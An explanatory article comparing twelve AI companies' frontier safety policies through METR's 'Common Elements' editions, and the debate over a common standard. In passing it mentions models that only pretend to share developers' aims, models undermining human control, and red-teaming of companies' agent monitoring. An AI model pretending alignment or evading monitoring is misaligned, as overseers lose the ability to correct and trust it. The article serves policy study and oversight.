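# METR's "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" and the debate over a common industry standard

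## How METR compared the companies' safety policies

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the documents in which AI companies explain how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to what they find. The later editions cover twelve companies, and their main finding is that most of the policies contain each of nine components, although what a component requires varies by company.

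### Where the policies came from

A frontier AI safety policy is mostly a set of conditional promises. The company names the severe harms it is concerned about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, picks a level of ability at which each harm becomes plausible, and tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company promises stronger barriers against misuse and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy). If it cannot provide these, it promises to hold the model back. According to the twelve-company edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the purpose is to keep risk at an acceptable level, though METR adds in a footnote that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable.

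METR itself proposed the idea in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. It published the post "Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)" on 26 September and changed its name that December, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. The post laid out the motivation for such policies and their basic structure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. In the post, ARC Evals also disclosed that it had helped Anthropic write one, which Anthropic had released a few days earlier.

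Anthropic built that first policy around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 1 includes systems such as chess programs. Anthropic placed its Claude models of the time at level 2, which covers systems that show early signs of dangerous ability but offer little that a search engine could not. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic undertook not to deploy a level 3 model if expert testers trying to break its safeguards found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It had not yet written level 4, but promised to define the safeguards for it before reaching level 3. The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Anthropic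 hoped that other leading companies would adopt the approach as a standard, so that they would compete on solving safety problems. It credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its own.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It used new terms, but the Federation of American Scientists found it structurally similar to the outline from ARC Evals. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came next. METR therefore compares documents of a type that it proposed, and it works with some of the companies that write them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and all five have given it access to models.

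Three companies had already published safety frameworks when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each of the sixteen promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes METR's founder Beth Barnes calling international agreement on "red lines" vital.

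AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the eight paragraphs of commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's life cycle, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain their mitigations, and to say what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed to keep improving their methods, to assign responsibility inside the company, to report publicly on how they carried out the commitments, and to explain what role, if any, outsiders play. They need not publish information if doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

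The commitments let a company base its thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A signatory could therefore comply with thresholds quite unlike Anthropic's levels. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

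### The editions

METR published the first edition on 29 August 2024. It covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only companies that METR then regarded as having published detailed commitments of the kind agreed in Seoul. A footnote mentions a fourth company, Magic, which had promised to test any frontier coding model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it. METR found eight components common to all three policies and presented them as elaborations of the Seoul commitments.

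The November 2024 edition kept the same three companies and eight components but updated the excerpts, since Anthropic had rewritten its policy in October. METR also changed its description of the risks. In August it wrote that language models could give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon, but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine. In November it dropped that comparison and reported that OpenAI had rated two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, a "medium" risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats.

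In March 2025, after the deadline set in Seoul, METR extended the comparison to twelve companies, adding Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The list of components grew from eight to nine, and METR added a table showing which policies contained each one.

The edition of 9 December 2025 covers the same twelve companies and quotes their revised policies. In March, xAI's policy was a draft that listed benchmarks the company "could" use. By December, the policy allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. OpenAI had moved autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, from the risks it formally tracks to a list of subjects that need more research. METR also quotes passages from the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 alongside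 the policies, though it cites nothing from SB 53 under halting development or capability elicitation.

That is the latest edition in METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November 2026. The comparison is now a year old, and it is out of date for at least one company. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 in December 2025, but METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached 3.4.

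### The nine elements

The 2025 editions look for these components in each policy:

- Capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.
- Model weight security: protection of the weights against theft or leaks.
- Deployment mitigations: measures that keep users from exploiting a dangerous ability, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring its answers.
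- Conditions for halting deployment: a promise not to release a model, or to withdraw it, while the safeguards fall short.
- Conditions for halting development: a promise to stop building a model further while the safeguards fall short.
- Full capability elicitation: testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do, so that the results do not understate the danger.
- Timing and frequency of evaluations: when the company tests its models, and how often.
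- Accountability: arrangements inside and outside the company for making sure that it follows its policy.
- Updating the policy: a plan for revising the document as knowledge improves.

Several of these elements depend on one another. Deployment mitigations don't protect against someone who steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the owner's filters. Thresholds depend on accurate evaluations. A model that refuses harmful requests may look harmless in an evaluation even though another prompt could get around the refusals. METR therefore describes elicitation methods such as retraining the model not to refuse, training it further on the relevant tasks, and giving it tools such as web search.

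METR made two changes to its list between 2024 and 2025. It renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds". The old label fit poorly, because METR had defined it in August 2024 as the thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk. A threat model is a route to harm, and a policy can name one without setting a capability level at which the company must act. Nvidia's policy, for instance, names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its potential risks, but METR does not credit it with capability thresholds in the March 2025 table. METR now lists each company's threat models separately.

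The other change split one component, "conditions for halting development and deployment", in two. The reasons for halting each are different. A company has reason to withhold a model from release when users could cause a catastrophe with it. Continued training can be dangerous even if the company never releases the model, because a thief might take the weights, and because some problems, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may be detectable only during training. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, makes the same distinction in its policy. It restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and pauses further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. Splitting the component let METR show that Amazon promises to withhold a dangerous model from release, while its policy, on METR's reading, contains no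 promise to stop developing one.

### Presence or absence

METR defines each element, explains in a paragraph or two why it matters, and then quotes the relevant passages from each company's policy, usually with page numbers. The March 2025 table lists the policies in which each element is "present", but does not grade how fully they cover it. METR does not rank the companies.

Commitments that METR lists under the same heading can differ in how specific they are. Under halting development, the December 2025 edition quotes Microsoft's commitment that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve enough to do so. METR also quotes a single sentence in which Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without specifying when a pause would be necessary or who would decide. Readers need the excerpts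 to judge how strong a commitment is.

METR notes some of the awkward cases in the text, including that Anthropic treats cyberattacks as needing further investigation and has set no threshold for them, and that Meta considers automated AI research only as something that might enhance a model's other abilities. When discussing the timing of evaluations, METR distinguishes companies that had not yet trained frontier models and had promised intensive testing only once their models came close to the frontier. Magic, for example, promised such testing once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability.

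The comparison also covers only what companies have written, not whether they ran the tests they described or kept their model weights as secure as they promised. Other METR projects come closer to checking this. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and another three weeks on OpenAI's. The table does not draw on any of that work. Inclusion in it does not imply approval either, since *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier version of METR's index, states that listing a policy does not endorse its substance.

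METR drew up its list of components in 2024 by looking for what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. A component that only two of them contained would not have qualified. These three companies appear in every row of the 2025 table because METR chose the components this way, so their appearance is no evidence that the industry has converged.

The nine other policies provide the more informative test, because METR had not used them to draw up the list. Any of the components could have been missing from them, and some were. Seven of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting development, but only four of these nine do. The test was imperfect, because METR renamed one component and split another before applying the list. It can also show only that a newer policy lacks something the first three had, not that the newer policies share something the first three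 lacked. For example, Cohere and Nvidia both include unlawful discrimination among their risks, but the table of elements has no row for it.

The comparison also covers only the twelve Seoul signatories whose documents METR accepted as safety policies, and as signatories they had all promised to cover much of the same ground. METR's earlier index lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It also left out IBM, because it had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework concerned AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories is included, so the comparison offers no evidence about what their policies would contain.

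## What the twelve policies share and where they differ

All twelve companies describe deployment mitigations, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Fewer companies include the other elements, and only seven commit to full capability elicitation. The table lists METR's counts out of twelve for the March and December 2025 editions and the companies behind each change.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
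|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
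| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |
| Total (calculated from METR's table) | 84 of 108 | 89 of 108 | Six added, one removed |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all 27 of their possible entries in each edition, as expected, since METR drew its list from their policies. The other nine companies' total rose from 57 of 81 possible entries (70%) to 62 (77%), again calculated from the table.

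Some of that rise probably reflects METR's rereading of the policies rather than new promises by the companies. In December, Meta and Cohere were still using documents they called first versions, yet METR credited each with an element it had not found in March. xAI, by contrast, had replaced its draft, gaining two elements and losing the one for the timing of evaluations.

Because so few entries change, METR's judgement on borderline passages matters. If tests for dangerous capabilities raise concern, for instance, Magic requires mitigations before it makes the model widely available. METR does not count this as a condition for halting deployment, but it does count xAI's limits on benchmark scores. A single passage can also give a company two entries, as METR quotes the same sentence from Microsoft under both halting deployment and halting development, and does the same with a sentence from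 G42.

### Which companies have which elements

In December, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. Amazon's had eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and Nvidia's five each, and Cohere's four. In March, Cohere's and Nvidia's had the fewest, with three each.

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia account for 13 of the 19 missing entries in December. None of the three has capability thresholds or commits to full elicitation. Without a threshold, it is hard to tell when a company's other promises take effect. For example, Naver promises to deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective, but METR finds no level of dangerous capability at which Naver would require stronger safeguards.

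METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia both emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing solely on catastrophe, and that Cohere concentrates on risks to the businesses that use its models. This focus partly explains their low counts, because a company mainly worried about insecure code or discriminatory outputs has less use for a threshold based on help with biological weapons.

The excerpts discussed below come from the December 2025 edition, and several companies have since revised their policies. Anthropic has replaced the version METR quoted, and Meta announced a replacement for its policy on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute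 complains that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Thresholds for biological risk

Nearly every company covers biological weapons, so readers can compare the thresholds for them fairly directly. The thresholds differ in whom a model would have to help, how much, and against what baseline that help is measured.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Its further "Critical" threshold covers models that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

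A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Amazon's threshold requires expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public research and tools and would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Each company applies a single threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

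Suppose a model could help a novice make a known pathogen but gave no useful advice on spreading it. The model could cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat, but not Amazon's, which also requires that the novice can deploy it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the help would add, which would depend on how many people were likely to try and how many would succeed.

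The policies also use different baselines, and the gap between them may widen with time. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, even as newer ones become available. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. If those tools include other companies' chatbots, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach as the chatbots improve, and a model could be far more useful than anything available in 2021 without crossing it. In the March edition, METR quoted Anthropic as using another baseline, the online resources of 2023, and assuming that the attacker had funding and up to a year.

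xAI measures something else altogether. Its one-in-twenty rule, based on a test that it built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, limits what a model will answer, whatever the model is capable of. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens can pass by refusing reliably. METR nevertheless lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds.

xAI's limit has the advantage of leaving little room for argument, because a model either meets it or does not. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still developing. Descriptions such as "meaningful uplift" are closer to the harm people fear, but somebody has to decide whether test results meet them.

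Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that the companies often did not explicitly state why they chose their thresholds or how test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm, and they recommended that future standards require both explanations.

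### Conditions for halting deployment

Nine companies have conditions for halting deployment, but they differ in what triggers a halt and who can decide against one.

Meta's 2025 policy classed a model as high risk if it significantly helped someone towards carrying out a catastrophic threat scenario. For these models it gave one of the plainest instructions, "Do not release". Meta also committed to reducing their risk to moderate levels, so the ban would presumably last only until the mitigations worked.

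G42 ties its rule to four levels of deployment safeguards. Level 2 safeguards should prevent even a determined person from reliably obtaining weapons advice. Level 4 safeguards should withstand concerted attempts backed by a state. If G42 misses the necessary level, the policy requires only that deployment be "restricted", so G42 could withhold the model entirely or offer it to a smaller group of users.

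OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can find that the safeguards fall short and recommend better ones or different conditions for deployment. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk, so a negative finding by the committee does not stop a release by itself.

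On paper, xAI relies on test scores. Besides the limit on restricted questions, it requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would therefore pass. This limit is easier to check than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimised", but it shows how lenient a numerical limit can be.

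Two other companies explicitly allow for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. When Microsoft's executives decide whether to approve a deployment, they receive a recommendation making the case that the model's risk is low or medium after mitigation and that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for the weights of each kind of dangerous model, but may accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

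The remedies also vary. Under the Anthropic policy that METR quoted, the company could use temporary measures that offered the same assurance as the missing safeguards. If it could not, it would replace the model with a less capable one, and if the problem was security, it would delete the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, notes that companies' commitments differ in, among other things, whether they call for deleting weights or only pausing development.

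Meta's replacement policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses gentler labels. "Deploy with mitigations" replaces "Do not release" for high-risk models, and "Develop with Mitigations" replaces "Stop development" for critical ones. The conditions for deployment and development have changed less than the labels. Meta still requires mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower before it deploys a high-risk model, and it would continue developing a critical model only after validating its safeguards.

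Meta's new policy is broader in one respect. The old critical threshold applied to models that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and the new one also applies to models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. A table that lists only whether each policy contains an element would probably show no change in either halting element, although the wording, the default and the threshold have all changed.

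### Testing, security and oversight

The policies also vary on elements that look more procedural. METR counts the timing of evaluations as present in the Naver, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon policies, but their schedules differ. Naver aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Microsoft checks models at least every six months. The Anthropic policy in METR's comparison called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of the resources behind a model that also accounts for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Amazon tests during training, before deployment and before major updates, but the passage METR quotes sets no interval.

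To secure model weights, Nvidia says it will initially limit access to essential personnel and adopt rigorous protocols. Google DeepMind refers to security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute, and recommends level 2 for a model that crosses its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. RAND intends that level to stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a motivated thief who is not working for a state. G42's highest level is meant to resist concerted, state-supported attempts. In its 2025 policy, Meta promised protections for critical models only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable.

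The policies differ even more on accountability. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist, while at Naver the board or its risk management committee decides. Anthropic committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions about safety were right. Ziosi and colleagues attribute some of this variety to corporate structure, since frontier AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. They found that most of the five policies they studied were ambiguous about, or did not address, whether the people responsible would have enough resources to do the job.

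### Which risks the policies cover

Biological weapons are the most widely shared concern. In METR's December list of threat models, all eleven companies other than Cohere include them in some form. Ten include cyberattacks, though Anthropic had not set a threshold for them, and Cohere includes the creation of malware.

Only six of the twelve companies treat automated AI research as a threat model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. They worry that AI systems could speed up their own development until dangerous abilities outpace safeguards. Their thresholds differ so much that a model could need stronger safeguards at OpenAI long before it needed them at Amazon. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Amazon's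 threshold requires a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.

Beyond these three subjects there is little agreement:

- Naver and xAI list loss of control, and Google DeepMind lists misalignment, which it describes as the risk that a model's reasoning abilities could let it undermine human control.
- Google DeepMind and Nvidia cover manipulation.
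- Magic alone lists autonomous replication as a threat model, although OpenAI names it as a subject for research.
- Cohere and Nvidia cover unlawful discrimination, and Cohere also covers child sexual exploitation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same pattern, in which most companies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and a minority also cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

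Revisions have not always brought the lists closer together. In March 2025, METR recorded persuasion as one of OpenAI's threat models, and Google DeepMind had no equivalent. By December, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. OpenAI had also moved nuclear and radiological threats to its research list, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon continued to group them with biological and chemical weapons. The lists have moved somewhat closer on loss of control, which Meta added in 2026. Meta's new policy concentrates on the risk that the company becomes unable to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor its behaviour afterwards.

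### METR's caveats and other comparisons

METR states that each policy takes a distinct approach to managing risk. It presents the nine elements as a description of the policies, not a recommendation of what a policy should contain. It also warns that a gap between a company's policy and the law does not necessarily mean the company is breaking the law, because METR may have missed a passage or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

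METR's footnote on acceptable risk matters in practice because companies rely on the term without an agreed definition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both aim to bring risk to an "acceptable" level, and Meta now makes acceptable risk the condition for continuing to develop a critical model. Two companies could therefore apply the same sentence to the same model and reach different decisions. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice likewise promise to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, using risk tiers they define themselves.

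Other comparisons have found similar components. In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, published an *Issue Brief* that divides a safety framework into risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The *Issue Brief* describes this as a preliminary consensus among member firms. It places METR's two halting elements under mitigation, and accountability and updating under governance. It also recommends that companies explain why they chose their thresholds, which METR does not treat as a separate element.

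When only a handful of companies had published frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum reported that every framework committed its company to measures such as restricting development and deployment if safeguards proved inadequate. In METR's table for March 2025, three of the twelve companies, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, had no conditions for halting either development or deployment. By December, this was true only of Cohere.

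Researchers linked to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, summarise what companies, governments and researchers think an effective framework should contain (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). Their paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, groups this content into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. METR's nine elements fit within those three areas.

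Some overlap between these lists was likely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR's comparison and drew on the Seoul commitments and its own members' policies. Buhl and colleagues were also writing about frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. Ziosi and colleagues, who cite all three comparisons, conclude that the policies increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in their terminology, processes and implementation.

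## What the overlap is taken to show about a common standard

A common standard could specify only the components of a safety policy, or it could also specify the thresholds and tests within them. METR's comparison is better evidence that companies could accept the first kind than the second, because most of them already have most of the components. The same overlap could also be used to argue that companies do not need a formal standard, since they are converging without one.

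### Turning the components into a template

In August 2025, METR released a template for a safety policy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, and put it in the public domain so that any company could copy it. METR drew first on the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act, and second on *Common Elements*. The template has sections on identifying risks, testing models, protecting weights, reporting incidents, assigning responsibility and revising the policy.

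METR also specified some thresholds, which it calls risk tiers. A model reaches the cyberattack tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security that could stop most attackers from stealing the weights. It would also have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities before releasing it.

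For chemical and biological weapons, METR's template draws on companies' past decisions. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each taken precautions because the model might have reached the company's own threshold. The template treats any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks as having reached the tier too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. Companies could therefore share a practical reference point even if they word their thresholds differently.

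However, METR says that the Code does not prescribe these tiers, that companies can adopt others, and that the suggested safeguards may not be sufficient. The template also does not necessarily represent METR's idea of a good policy. It shows that the shared components fit together in one document, but not that companies would accept the same numbers.

### Which laws have passed

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, provides some evidence that a common standard is politically feasible. It compares six US state bills with the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine require or propose that developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. CSIS found that the most burdensome bills had failed, while more modest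 ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. In New York, legislators removed two of the stricter provisions from the RAISE Act before it became law: a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk, and mandatory evaluation by outsiders.

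CSIS does not mention METR's comparison, and the pattern it describes rests on a handful of bills. It attributes the loss of stricter provisions largely to industry opposition, so the modest laws may have passed because they required little that was new from companies. Illinois is a partial exception because it approved a law that requires outside evaluation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies. If those become law, the limits CSIS described will have been short-lived.

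### What the EU Code and SB 53 leave to companies

The EU Code and SB 53 both formally require capability thresholds, which were already common practice, but largely let companies decide what the thresholds are.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, as METR quotes it, a signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a signatory may add other criteria, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company can't wait for a dangerous ability to appear before deciding where the next tier begins. But the measure does not set how capable a model must be to enter a tier, so one signatory could adopt METR's eight-hour hacking test while another chose tasks that take an expert a month.

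Section 22757.12 of SB 53, which METR also quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows but does not require several tiers of thresholds, and the passage does not require thresholds to be measurable. SB 53 does define how large a harm counts as catastrophic, which CSIS summarises as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two companies could accept that definition and still disagree about how much help a model must give a would-be attacker before the model needs stronger safeguards.

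SB 53 also gives companies' own promises some legal force. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. However, it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. The fines could discourage companies from making precise promises, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague one.

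California could still ask for more detail in company frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. According to the report, the law relies on companies to design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise, and has government bodies verify their claims.

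### The argument that voluntary convergence is enough

The overlap could also be used to argue against a formal standard. The argument would be that companies have adopted many of the same components voluntarily and keep revising their policies as they learn. A formal standard would add compliance costs and might lock in immature testing methods, while requiring little that the companies do not already do.

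Stelling and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both cite METR's comparison, but neither group argues this. Ziosi and colleagues make recommendations for future standards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without more specific and binding commitments, or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

The most similar arguments come from people discussing self-regulation more generally. US Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño of the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies as in many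 ways a positive step, but thought it left other questions unanswered.

That agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one of two recent attempts at a voluntary common standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and review by an independent board committee (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The other is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to base on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors,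 but its enforcement powers are still unclear (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). In the latest reports, from late September, the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

Voluntary convergence is difficult to rely on partly because companies can reverse it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. It now says it may update them if it considers this necessary. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy,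 though it explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may weaken its public wording without weakening its internal practices.

Even when a company acts cautiously, the outcome depends on its own judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to limit access, and that another company might have released the model for commercial or strategic reasons.

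### Shared sources

The twelve companies' agreement on the same components would be stronger evidence that they had chosen well if they had worked separately. METR had proposed this type of policy in 2023, all twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and later companies could read the earlier policies, so some may have copied. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, Anthropic and G42 both promise to solicit outside views on "capability and safeguards assessments". The shared wording makes it less likely that the two companies arrived at this commitment independently, though it does not prove that G42 copied Anthropic.

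CSIS similarly says that the laws and frameworks it studied evolved together, with many of the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views to regulators in several places. The resemblance between the laws and the companies' policies therefore doesn't independently confirm that either has the right contents.

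This objection weakens the claim that a common standard is feasible less. That claim depends mainly on the fact that businesses as different as Nvidia, which makes chips, and Naver, which runs a search engine, could work from a similar outline, whether or not they invented it themselves. But their agreement to an outline does not show that they would accept a demanding version of it.

The argument that formal standards are unnecessary is weakened more, because governments helped bring about the convergence. Nine of the twelve companies published their policies only after the Seoul commitments had listed what to include and set a deadline. Six signatories published nothing, and Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had no frameworks either. Without government involvement, companies might have converged much less.

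### How low the shared level may be

A standard based on what most companies already promise might require little of them. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the minimum common denominator that stakeholders could agree on. The March 2026 revision of SaferAI's study gives more detail on what the companies' policies contain.

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A policy scored lower for saying that a company "may" do something than for saying that it will. In the overall scores, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere received the lowest, 8%, and the median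 was 18%.

The six companies whose policies contain all nine of METR's elements scored between 18% and 34% on SaferAI's benchmark, so a company can have every element and still fall far short. Some of what SaferAI found missing is not on METR's list. Eight companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown types of risk, and the other four scored 10%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. A standard drawn only from METR's nine elements could leave both gaps in place.

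The scores have several limits:

- Like METR, SaferAI assessed only what companies had written, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score poorly. One that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the model card (a public account of its testing) that its framework led people to expect.
- The criteria reward a company for describing a process, not for designing it well. A company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.
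- The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. The industries behind it have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a field this young.
- Scoring involves judgement, although SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 individual scores. The paper also gives slightly different governance scores in different places, such as 38% and 42% for G42.
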